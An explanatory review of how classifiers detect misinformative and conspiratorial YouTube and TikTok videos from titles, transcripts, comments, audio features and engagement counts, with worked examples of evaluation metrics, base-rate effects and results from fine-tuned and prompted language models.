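# Detecting misinformative videos from titles, comments and audio, and how manipulated comments mislead the detectors

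## What a misinformation classifier for videos does and how it is scored

A misinformation classifier for videos estimates how likely a video is to spread false or misleading claims. It uses the words in the title and speech, the sound of the voice, the numbers of views and likes, and the comments. Platforms use classifiers to choose which videos to stop recommending or send to human reviewers. Outside researchers use them to estimate how much misinformation a platform hosts or recommends when there are millions of videos, too many for a team to watch.

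In *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms*, Li, Ai and Hassan (2025) reviewed 296 academic papers from 2014 to 2024. They sorted misinformative videos into seven types, ranging from satire that some viewers take literally, through misleading thumbnails and old footage passed off as new, to events that never happened. Nearly half the papers deal with YouTube's longer videos and 27% with short-video platforms such as TikTok.

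### One video, from upload to score

Suppose a man uploads an eleven-minute video called "What the water company is hiding", in which he claims that officials secretly put a sedative in his town's drinking water.

Before publishing a video, the uploader writes a title, a description and a set of tags, which are keywords meant to help people find the video. Together these make up the snippet, though some studies leave out the tags. The uploader controls every word of the snippet. Both the snippet and the soundtrack are available as soon as the video is published, and software can measure acoustic features of the soundtrack, such as loudness and pitch.

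The transcript, which is the spoken words as text, can take longer. The uploader may provide one. If he does not, YouTube's speech recognition usually produces one. According to YouTube's help page *Use automatic captioning*, automatic captions may not be ready at upload, accents and background noise cause errors, and a long silence at the beginning can prevent captions altogether. A transcript normally follows the speech closely, but the uploader can edit it, even when it was generated automatically.

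Engagement counts (views, likes, dislikes and the number of comments) start at zero and grow as people watch. Comments also arrive only after publication, and unlike the title and the transcript, they are written by strangers. But the uploader can hold comments for approval, block chosen words, hide particular users, limit commenting to subscribers and members, or turn comments off, according to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*. The uploader can also choose whether the top comments or the newest appear first, according to YouTube's *Choose comment settings*.

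Classifiers seldom use all of a video's comments. The YouTube search audit *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) used the top 100 for each video, and *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) used the top 200 by YouTube's relevance ranking. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid could not analyse videos that had comments disabled or were no longer available, and they note that both are more common than average among conspiratorial videos.

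Most of the recent detection models that Li and colleagues reviewed then follow the same three steps. Encoding turns each input into a list of numbers, fusion joins the lists, and classification turns the result into a verdict, usually through a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags videos that score above a threshold. Faddoul and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, while Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) chose 0.7 in *It is just a flu* to reduce false alarms. An hour after upload, a classifier can score the water video only on its snippet, its sound and perhaps its transcript. A week later, it may also have several hundred comments to use, which can change the score.

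### What the labels mean

A classifier learns from examples labelled by people, called annotators, so what it learns to detect depends on what they were looking for. Four targets recur in this literature, and they partly overlap.

A *misinformative* video, in the broad sense, is one that a study's annotators judged to spread false, misleading or seriously one-sided claims. In *Towards Automatic Detection of Misinformation in Online Medical Videos* (Hou, Loeb and colleagues, 2019), for example, urologists labelled prostate cancer videos, and those they judged misinformative included videos that relied heavily on anecdote or promoted a therapy without mentioning its risks.

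Faddoul and colleagues looked for *conspiratorial* videos, meaning those whose main thesis explains events as secret plots by powerful forces, contradicts the scientific consensus, relies on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and cannot be falsified. In *YouNICon*, a dataset of YouTube videos from channels known for conspiracy theories, Liaw, Huang and colleagues (2023) distinguish conspiracy theories from misinformation. They define misinformation as incorrect information but treat the intent of powerful people as essential to a conspiracy theory, so a conspiracy theory in this sense could turn out to be true.

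Papadamou and colleagues asked annotators to label a video *pseudoscientific* if it met any of four criteria: opposition to the scientific consensus, unfalsifiable beliefs, hypotheses not tested by the scientific method, or explanations based on secret plots. This definition covers both astrology and the claim that 5G masts cause COVID-19. *Borderline* is YouTube's policy term for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so.

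The water video is conspiratorial and, if the water is clean, misinformative. It is also pseudoscientific under the secret-plot criterion. A video that sells a herbal cancer cure without accusing anyone would be misinformative and pseudoscientific but not conspiratorial. Classifiers with the same score in different studies may therefore be detecting different kinds of video, which is one reason to compare their scores carefully.

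Debunking videos complicate the labels further. Someone who refutes the water rumour will use many of the same words as the man who started it. Faddoul and colleagues report that their classifier sometimes flagged debunking videos by mistake. Some researchers give these videos their own class. *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions* (2021) sorts videos into misinformation, debunking and neutral. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election videos, uses four classes. Of its 1,741 labelled videos, 124 supported election misinformation, 257 opposed it, 228 were neutral and 1,132 were irrelevant.

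Annotators also disagree with one another, often badly. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Papadamou and colleagues had three crowd workers label each video and got a kappa of 0.14, which rose to 0.24 after they dropped the 915 videos on which all three workers disagreed. Liaw and colleagues, who also took the majority vote of three workers, reached 0.41. Their workers saw only the title, description, tags and first 1,000 characters of the transcript, so they could easily miss a conspiracy claim ten minutes into a video. On medical topics, lay people often lack the knowledge to recognise a false claim, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media*.

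A classifier therefore learns its annotators' judgement. In *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*, La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (2025) reviewed a sample of their models' errors on the YouNICon videos and found many where the human label looked wrong. They also suspect that the model they trained on those labels did well partly because it had picked up the annotators' biases.

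### From words to a score

An older and still common way to turn text into numbers is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form, it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If "sedative" occurs six times in the water video's transcript and appears in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, its weight is 6 × ln(100), or about 28. The word "the" appears in all 10,000, so its weight is 0 however often the man says it, because ln(1) is 0.

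Logistic regression can turn such numbers into a score. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to fit the scores to the labelled examples as closely as possible. A linear support vector machine also computes a weighted sum, but it is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, allowing for some examples on the wrong side. It suits small datasets with many features.

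Neither method accounts for word order when given single-word counts, so neither can distinguish "the water is safe, not drugged" from "the water is drugged, not safe". Language models handle word order better. Developers first train a model such as RoBERTa, from 2019, on large amounts of ordinary text, and researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own labelled videos. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Liaw and colleagues kept only the first 200 tokens of each description and transcript. With larger language models, researchers can skip fine-tuning and ask in a written prompt whether a video promotes a conspiracy theory.

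A classifier can memorise its training examples, so a fair test needs videos it was not trained on. When labelled videos are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the videos into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

Judging a classifier's score also requires a baseline for comparison. The majority-class baseline is a program that gives every video the most common label, and it can be hard to beat. Papadamou and colleagues report an accuracy of 79%, meaning that their classifier gave 79% of videos the right label. But 4,409 of their 5,734 videos, or 77%, belonged to the class "other", so a program that labeled every video "other" would have scored only about two percentage points lower.

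### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy hides this problem, and researchers therefore report two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are truly misinformative (or conspiratorial, or whatever the target is). Recall is the share of the misinformative videos that the classifier flags. A cautious classifier tends to have high precision and low recall, an alarmist one the reverse. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

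F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

Judging by accuracy alone can favor a classifier that detects nothing, as the results of Liaw and colleagues show. One video in five in their test set was conspiratorial, so a baseline that always answered "no" had an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero. Logistic regression had a lower accuracy, 77.5%, but found 77.5% of the conspiracy videos, with a precision of 46%. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a precision of 62% and a recall of 75%, for an F1 of 0.68.

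In the comparison of models by Papadamou and colleagues, recall equals accuracy in every row. This happens when recall is averaged over both classes, weighted by their size. If they calculated it this way, their recall of 0.79 does not measure the share of pseudoscientific videos that the classifier caught.

### Rare videos and false alarms

Precision also depends on how common the target class is among the videos the classifier scores, even if the classifier doesn't change.

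Suppose 500 of 10,000 videos, or 5%, are conspiratorial. A classifier with a recall of 86%, the figure Faddoul and colleagues measured for theirs, flags 430 of those 500. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, a value assumed here for illustration, it also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 harmless videos. Only 430 of the 1,380 flagged videos are then conspiratorial, a precision of 31%.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With p for the share of conspiracy videos, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate,

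precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Keeping r at 86% and f at 10% and changing only p gives the following results for 10,000 videos:

| Share that is conspiratorial | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 430 | 950 | 31% |
| 1% | 86 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 9 | 999 | under 1% |

Neglecting the effect of prevalence, p, is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the name to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. If 5% of videos are conspiracy videos, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.3% to restore precision to 78%.

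Research datasets are near the top of that table because their makers search for positive examples. When Liaw and colleagues sampled videos from channels known for conspiracy theories, only about 20% were conspiratorial, so they used a preliminary model to find likelier candidates, which raised the share to 36%. Whole platforms are probably near the bottom. La Rocca and colleagues treat 5% as an upper bound for YouTube. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2024) estimates the share at around 0.1% of American TikTok videos at least a minute long. This figure is presented as a lower bound and is based on videos identified by their hashtags.

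La Rocca and colleagues measured how the share of conspiracy videos affects precision on real videos, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from late 2024. Precision was 62% on their version of the YouNICon data, where about 36% of videos were conspiracy videos, and 75% with equal numbers of both classes. Recall was 85% both times. Both results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 29% of the other videos. At that rate, precision would be only 13% if 5% of videos were conspiracy videos. Corso and colleagues also saw precision fall with RoBERTa, from 83% on balanced data to 68% with about one conspiracy video for every eight others, though their labels and the amount of training data changed too.

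Whether such a classifier is still worth running depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or, if nobody checks, penalises an innocent uploader. La Rocca and colleagues calculated each model's total weighted error, assuming that 5% of videos were conspiracy videos. When a false alarm counted as much as a missed conspiracy video, every model they tested did worse than flagging nothing. When a miss counted nine times as much, several did better than flagging nothing, and the best, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had about 73% of the weighted error of flagging nothing. When Papadamou and colleagues used their classifier to study YouTube's recommendations, one of the team checked every flagged video by hand, which removed the false alarms but not the misses.

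## Reading titles, descriptions and transcripts

Titles, descriptions and transcripts are all text, so the same methods work on each of them. Tf-idf treats every word as a separate item, so a classifier that learns to associate "sedative" with conspiracy videos learns nothing about "tranquilliser" from it. Word vectors, which became popular after 2013, reduce this problem. A word vector is a list of roughly 100 to 300 numbers that a program computes from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a transcript gives one vector for the whole video. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid used fastText, a word-vector method, for the snippet.

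Averaging word vectors loses word order, as tf-idf does. A transformer such as RoBERTa also starts with a vector for each word, but it recalculates every vector several times using the other words in the passage, so "drugged" gets a different vector after "not" than after "secretly". A final layer turns the result into a score. Large language models are bigger transformers that generate text, and researchers can prompt them instead of fine-tuning them.

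### What a title reveals

A title like "What the water company is hiding" reveals a video's topic and accusing tone before anyone watches it. Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier can detect misinformation from titles and descriptions alone in *DariMis*. Their annotators sorted 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, an official language of Afghanistan, into misinformation, partly true and true. A transformer pre-trained on Persian text and fine-tuned on these labels found 67% of the misinformative videos in the test set, with a precision of 71%. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes. It labelled 95 of the 313 misinformative videos partly true and only 8 true.

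Baktash and colleagues also tried two ways of giving the model the text. Joining the title and description into one passage gave 60% recall and 78% precision. Marking where the title ended and the description began raised recall to 67% but lowered precision to 71%. They think the marking helped the model detect titles that don't match their descriptions. But F1 averaged over the three classes barely changed, so the model may simply have become more likely to flag videos in general.

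The error analysis shows that judging by tone led the classifier to flag true videos with emotional wording and miss misinformation in calm language. Videos without a description made up roughly a third of the dataset but a larger share of the errors.

The titles of some misinformative videos contain no warning. *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions* gives the example of "Question & Answer at The 2018 Sydney Vaccination Conference", in which viewers hear that good nutrition protects them better than vaccines do. Conversely, a debunking video can have an alarming title. A video refuting the water rumour might well be called "Is the water company hiding something?", and a classifier that sees only the title has little chance of telling it apart from a video spreading the rumour.

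### Classifying the spoken words

Titles of this kind were one reason *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions* used captions. The other was that views, likes, dislikes and comment counts looked much the same for misinformative and debunking videos. The study did not train a classifier on titles or counts for comparison.

The researchers started with 2,943 labelled videos on five topics: vaccines, the 11 September attacks, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft secretly spray chemicals), the moon landings and the flat Earth. After excluding videos that YouTube had removed and those with very short captions or none, they had 2,125. They deleted punctuation, numbers and very common words from the captions, averaged the word vectors, and trained separate classifiers for each topic. To make up for the shortage of misinformative and debunking videos, they added artificial training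 examples with values between those of real ones.

With three classes (misinformation, debunking and neutral), the best F1 ranged from 0.85 for the moon landings to 0.90 for the 11 September attacks. These scores are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried 28 types of classifier with four sets of word vectors and reported the best combination for each topic. The scores are also averages weighted by class size, and 69% of the videos were neutral. The paper doesn't give scores for each class, so a reader cannot tell how often the classifiers labelled debunking videos as misinformation.

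The researchers then merged debunking and neutral videos into one class, and F1 rose to between 0.92 and 0.97. These high scores largely reflect how rare misinformation was in the data. Only 21 of the 302 moon-landing videos were misinformative, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 93% of the time, against 96% for the best classifier. AUC is more informative here. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen misinformative video a higher score than a randomly chosen other video, so guessing gives 0.5. The moon-landing classifier reached 0.74, and the chemtrail classifier, whose data included 135 misinformative videos, reached 0.90.

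Liaw and colleagues did compare the fields directly, by fine-tuning RoBERTa on each one separately. The rates they report correspond to a test set of 400 videos, 80 of them conspiratorial, which allows the results to be written as counts:

| Text given to RoBERTa | Conspiracy videos found (of 80) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 55 | 54 | 0.58 |
| Tags | 55 | 51 | 0.59 |
| Description | 56 | 53 | 0.59 |
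| Transcript | 66 | 71 | 0.61 |
| All four | 60 | 37 | 0.68 |

The transcript helped find more conspiracy videos but caused the most false alarms. Combining the fields roughly halved the false alarms but led to six missed videos. Logistic regression scored 0.58, no better than RoBERTa with the title alone.

This comparison probably understates the value of transcripts, because both RoBERTa and the annotators received only the opening of each one.

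A sliding window is one way around RoBERTa's length limit. *Identifying Misinformation on YouTube through Transcript Contextual Analysis with Transformer Models* (Christodoulou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2023) splits each transcript into overlapping pieces of 128 tokens, classifies each piece and combines the results into one verdict. This method uses the whole transcript, but the model never processes more than a minute of speech at once. If a debunker plays a long clip of a false claim and refutes it afterwards, the claim and the refutation fall into different windows.

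Their results differed sharply between two datasets. Fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly classified 94% of transcripts from videos mostly about vaccines, but only 52% of those from 408 science and pseudoscience videos in the dataset of Papadamou and colleagues. Always answering "science" would have been right for 55% of the 408, so RoBERTa did worse than that baseline even though these were clear cases on which the original annotators had agreed unanimously.

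Christodoulou and colleagues also tried few-shot learning, which trains a model on very few labelled examples. Their version adjusts the model so that texts of the same class get similar vectors. This raised accuracy on the pseudoscience videos to 72%, but reached only 82% on the vaccine videos. Ordinary fine-tuning probably failed on the pseudoscience set partly because the set is small. The variety of its topics may also have contributed, since videos on a single topic repeat the same claims and phrases.

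The 94% may also be too high. Christodoulou and colleagues count 652 misinformative transcripts in the vaccine set. *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions* draws on the same audit dataset but lists at most 450 misinformative videos across all five topics. If some videos appear more than once, copies of training videos may have ended up in the test set.

### Prompting a language model

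La Rocca and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the YouNICon videos. Of the 3,161 labelled videos, 2,515 were still available, and 897 of those were conspiratorial. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on part of this set and tested it on another part. They prompted the language models without labelled examples, using one of two prompts. The simple prompt asked for a 1 if the video was about a conspiracy theory and a 0 if not. The other began with a long definition of a conspiracy theory.

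Each prompt contained the transcript, title, description, tags, category, channel name and up to 20 of the top comments. Because the comments were included, the test did not isolate the uploader's words. La Rocca and colleagues report no run without comments, which would show how much the comments contributed.

| Classifier | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | none | 0.695 | 0.633 | 0.66 |
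| Llama 3.3 70B | definition | 0.618 | 0.852 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | simple | 0.567 | 0.920 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | simple | 0.645 | 0.674 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | definition | 0.520 | 0.887 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | simple | 0.421 | 0.968 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, with thumbnail | definition | 0.396 | 0.949 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, with thumbnail | simple | 0.425 | 0.649 | 0.51 |
| Flagging every video | none | 0.357 | 1.000 | 0.53 |

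(The F1 column and the last row follow from the published figures.)

Most of the language models flagged too many videos. RoBERTa had the highest precision but missed more than a third of the conspiracy videos. The definition in the prompt made the largest Llama model more cautious and Mistral less cautious, so researchers cannot predict a prompt's effect on one model from its effect on another.

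The vision model, which received the thumbnail as well as the text, did about as badly as flagging every video. La Rocca and colleagues conclude that thumbnails add little and may even make detection worse. They suggest this is because many conspiracy videos just show someone talking to a camera, which is plausible. But they compared the vision model with other models, not with the same model without the thumbnail, so the poor result may be due to the model instead.

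La Rocca and colleagues also calculated the weighted error without assuming that 5% of videos were conspiracy videos, using the actual share in YouNICon instead. They divided each classifier's weighted error by that of flagging every video or flagging none, whichever was lower, so a classifier is worth using if the result is below 1. With the definition prompt, Llama 3.3 missed about 133 conspiracy videos and wrongly flagged about 472 others, a total of 605 mistakes if both kinds count equally. Flagging nothing would have missed all 897 conspiracy videos, so Llama's result is 605/897, or 0.67, compared with 0.69 for RoBERTa.

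When a miss counted nine times as much as a false alarm, Llama 3.3 with the simple prompt did best, with a weighted error of 0.79, while RoBERTa's rose to 2.13. When a false alarm counted nine times as much as a miss, every classifier did worse than flagging nothing. RoBERTa came closest, at 3.08.

For a more realistic test, La Rocca and colleagues drew 10,000 random videos from YouTube-Commons, a collection of about two million freely licensed videos. After they removed unavailable and non-English videos, 6,943 remained. The models flagged 1.6% of these, about 110.

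That is far fewer than the 2,000 or so that Llama 3.3 would have flagged at its YouNICon error rate, where it wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless videos. The difference is most likely because YouNICon's harmless videos come from channels known for conspiracy theories and so resemble conspiracy videos, whereas a random sample is full of lectures and music. False-alarm rates measured on YouNICon are therefore probably much too high for YouTube as a whole. The 1.6% is not an estimate of how common conspiracy videos are, because the researchers did not check the videos on which the models agreed, and because freely licensed videos include an unusual amount of educational material.

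La Rocca and colleagues had two people label 87 of the videos on which Llama 3.3 and Mistral disagreed, and a third person settled the differences. The first two labellers also agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.33. Measured against the final labels, Llama had a precision of 43% and a recall of 80%, Mistral 7.5% and 20%, and RoBERTa 45% and 33%. Only 15 of the videos were labelled as conspiracy videos, of which Llama found 12, RoBERTa 5 and Mistral 3. The researchers warn against treating these numbers as a measure of overall performance.

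Some of the models' apparent mistakes on YouNICon are probably due to wrong labels. The annotators read only the opening of each transcript, and in some videos the conspiracy theory came up later, after a long harmless stretch. Other videos had no transcript and made their claims in on-screen text, which neither the annotators nor the text-only models received.

### Separating debunking from promotion

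In both of their prompts, La Rocca and colleagues asked whether the video "talks about a conspiracy theory". A video that refutes the water rumour does talk about one, so a model that flags it has answered correctly. Separating videos that promote a conspiracy theory from videos that refute it requires asking about the speaker's position.

In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) chose eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that treatment with medication merely replaces one drug with another. Clinical researchers then labelled whether each of 310 YouTube videos supported each myth, opposed it or did neither. The model received each video's title, description, transcript and tags. The most successful version also received five labelled examples.

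GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best of the ten language models the researchers tested, with a macro F1 between 0.82 and 0.87 depending on the myth. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a model cannot score well by getting only the largest class right, and often confusing supporting with opposing videos would lower its scores for both classes. This makes the result better evidence that a classifier can recognise debunking than the weighted scores of the caption study. However, the test set was unusually favourable because the researchers had picked videos to get a balanced mix of positions.

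Jung and colleagues wanted to label 164,000 videos, but using GPT-4o for all of them would have been expensive. So they had GPT-4o label 1,466 videos and trained DeBERTa, a much smaller transformer, on those labels. DeBERTa alone scored between 0.60 and 0.78. Using DeBERTa for the easy cases and GPT-4o for the rest raised the scores to between 0.68 and 0.86. The share sent to GPT-4o ranged from 5% to 67%, depending on the myth. They estimate that this combination cost 94% less than using GPT-4o for everything.

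### Tests published in 2026

The models in the YouNICon comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Studies published in 2026 include newer models, but they use different videos and questions, so their scores do not show how much a newer model would improve on Llama 3.3. The studies do show how the remaining difficulties have shifted.

Length is less of an obstacle, since many language models can now take in a long transcript whole. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, tested whether shortening the transcript does any harm. They used 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which one of the researchers had labelled fake and 10 real. The same language model classified every video four times, always with the title and description:

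| Form of the transcript | Fake videos missed (of 64) | Real videos flagged (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 6 | 90.5% |
| Medical sentences only | 9 | 4 | 82.4% |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 | 77.0% |
| Summary | 32 | 2 | 54.1% |

Half of the fake videos passed as real when a summary replaced the speech. Wake and colleagues found that the summaries contained less language that was emotional or hesitant and a higher share of institutional and technical terms, which may have made the videos seem more trustworthy. Extracting the medical sentences missed 77% of the relevant ones in the eight videos that they checked by hand.

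The full transcript was clearly best for catching fake videos, but the model also flagged six of the ten real ones as fake. Labelling every video fake would have given an accuracy of 86%. Ten real videos are too few to show much about how often the model raises false alarms.

A long transcript can also make a single false claim harder to find. For *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected 336 TikTok videos from searches about pregnancy and the months after birth, and clinicians marked the inaccurate statements in the transcripts. Four language models then judged either single statements or whole videos, and their performance was about 15% lower on whole videos. Performance fell least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, which identified inaccuracies in whole videos with 84.2% accuracy. For comparison, 59% of the videos were accurate. Among the Qwen models, which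 ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones did hardly any better.

Balloli and colleagues consider these models too unreliable to work without human supervision. Researchers already use newer models to label videos for audits. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer videos in TikTok's search results, used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model's labels agreed well with human labels (kappa 0.75), but the comparison covered only 50 videos. It also labeled each video from a single screenshot, so it could miss claims that appeared earlier or later.

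Images were more useful in other tasks than for La Rocca and colleagues. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (Naveed, Pervez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell when a YouTube thumbnail misrepresents its video. The models compared the thumbnail with the subtitles and a written description of the footage, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was right 93.8% of the time. The task was made easier because the researchers had removed every video on which their two annotators disagreed. A thumbnail can evidently help in checking whether it matches the content, even if it is little help in judging whether the content is true.

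Footage also matters more when the deception is in the pictures. In tests, *HyperClaim* (2026), a detector trained to find false videos, was 70.4% accurate with text alone. Adding a transcript of the speech raised accuracy to 73.2%, and adding the footage instead raised it to 80.5%.

Some misinformative videos can't be detected from their words and pictures alone. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, assembled 222 videos that professional editors or image-generating programs had altered, for example by cutting out the provocation before a fight. They kept only videos that two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had viewed without detecting the manipulation. They then asked nine models to search the web for related footage and explain what was false.

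GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 61% of the individual falsehoods and giving a complete explanation for 43% of the videos. It found 99% of the falsehoods in videos that spliced in other footage to exaggerate or play down an event, but only 11% in videos where a program had swapped one person's face for another's. All 222 videos were manipulated, so the test does not measure how often a model with web search would flag a genuine video as manipulated.

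## Listening to the voice and counting views, likes and comments

A video's sound and its counts of views, likes and comments may contain evidence that its words do not. Measuring how much they add requires testing them on the same videos as the words, as Hou and colleagues did in their 2019 study of prostate cancer videos on YouTube. The study is small and old, but its results are directly comparable because it tested the transcript, the sound and the counts separately and then together, always with a linear support vector machine.

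### The prostate cancer videos

Hou and colleagues searched YouTube for ordinary phrases such as "prostate cancer screening", and then for phrases likely to turn up misinformation, such as "prostate cancer miracle cure". They kept English videos that were shorter than 30 minutes, had no more than two speakers and were licensed for reuse. They left out animations and artificial voices because they needed sound they could measure well. The final 250 videos had more than 10 million views in total.

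Urologists watched the videos and rated each from 1 (no misinformation) to 5 (the most). They gave 132 videos a 1, 43 a 2, 38 a 3, 26 a 4 and 11 a 5. Since high ratings were rare, the researchers reduced the scale to two classes, labelling the 132 videos rated 1 as trustworthy and the 118 rated 2 or higher as misinformative. In one misinformative video, a man says he refused surgery and healed his cancer with raw fruit, fasting and turmeric, and sends viewers to a link about a "miracle cure". But more than a third of the misinformative videos were rated only 2.

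These mild cases make the labels less certain than they seem. Two urologists rated a random tenth of the videos, and their ratings were within one point of each other 92% of the time. That measure counts a 1 and a 2 as agreement, even though one score means trustworthy and the other misinformative. How often the urologists agreed on the final label is therefore unknown.

### From a sound wave to 384 numbers

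To measure a voice, software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. Hou and colleagues used 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a 25-millisecond frame contains 400 measurements. The eleven-minute water video would produce about 66,000 frames.

The acoustic set that worked best for Hou and colleagues starts with 16 numbers for each frame:

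- Loudness. The software squares the measurements in the frame, averages them and takes the square root.
- Pitch, which depends on how fast the speaker's vocal folds vibrate. The software looks for the delay after which the wave repeats itself. A wave that repeats every 8 milliseconds has a pitch of 125 hertz.
- The harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the repeating part of the sound with the rest. It is low for a hoarse or breathy voice.
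- The zero-crossing rate, meaning how often the wave changes sign. It is high for hissing sounds such as "s".
- Twelve mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies.

The mel-frequency coefficients take a few more steps. The software measures the energy in a series of frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing distinguishes low frequencies more finely. A common formula for this scale is

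mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 200 to 300 hertz covers about 119 mels, while going from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and combines the results. With M bands and E_m for the energy in band m, coefficient number k is, apart from a constant factor,

c_k = Σ log(E_m) × cos(πk(m − ½)/M), summed over m = 1 to M

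In c₁, the cosine is positive for the low bands and negative for the high ones, so c₁ is large when low frequencies dominate. The later coefficients describe finer details of the spectrum. The coefficients depend on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, which makes them useful in speech recognition, but they also depend on the microphone and the room.

The software also calculates how each of the 16 numbers changes from frame to frame, which makes 32 series of values. It then summarises each series with 12 statistics:

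- the mean, the standard deviation and two measures of the distribution's shape (skewness and kurtosis)
- the highest and lowest values, where they occur, and the range between them
- the starting height, slope and average squared error of a straight line fitted to the series

The result is a single vector of 16 × 2 × 12 = 384 numbers. For the water video, this would reduce about two million values to 384 and discard almost all information about the order of the sounds.

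### Why the voice might help

Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009), in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*, put these features together for a competition in recognising emotion, not for detecting misinformation. The recordings were of 51 German-speaking children giving orders to a robot dog that was sometimes made to disobey to provoke a reaction. A classifier using the 384 numbers could tell negative from other speech with an average recall of about 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

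Emotion changes a person's voice by changing how they breathe and form sounds. Someone promoting a miracle cure may speak with more excitement, fear or hope than a urologist comparing treatments. If that difference is common enough, a classifier can learn to use it to detect misinformation. *Qualitative research on undergraduate nursing students' recognition and response* offers some support for this idea, since nursing students said that a presenter's tone and rhythm had helped to convince them of false health claims.

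However, each step is weak. The relation between emotion and sound is inconsistent. *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions* cites one study that linked a higher average pitch to negative emotion and another that linked it to positive emotion. Emotion is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since a speaker can be right or wrong whether frightened or calm. Nor can a classifier rely on signs of lying, because many people who spread misinformation believe it, perhaps including the man who credits turmeric with his recovery.

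The speech samples in the two studies also differ in length. Schuller and colleagues divided about nine hours of speech into 18,216 pieces, each averaging less than two seconds, because a speaker's emotion can change within a longer stretch. Hou and colleagues summarised whole videos, which lasted about five minutes on average. About 40% of their videos had two speakers, mostly in interviews with doctors and patients. The average pitch of such a video may match neither person's voice.

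### What each signal added

Hou and colleagues tested their classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. Precision and recall in the table refer to the misinformative videos:

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answering "trustworthy") | 52.8% | none flagged | 0% |
| Best acoustic set | 58.5% | 57.9% | 47.7% |
| Engagement counts, length and category | 61.6% | 96.0% | 21.1% |
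| Words and word pairs in the transcript | 71.6% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| All transcript features | 72.4% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| Words and word pairs, engagement and acoustic sets | 72.4% | 76.4% | 68.9% |
| Everything | 74.4% | 76.5% | 73.2% |

The transcript was by far the most useful input. Most of its value came from single words and word pairs, weighted by tf-idf. Grammar, readability scores and a dictionary of psychological word categories added less than one percentage point to the accuracy. But the way the researchers found the videos probably made misinformation easier to recognise from the transcript than it would be in a random sample, because a search for "miracle cure" tends to return videos that contain those words or similar ones.

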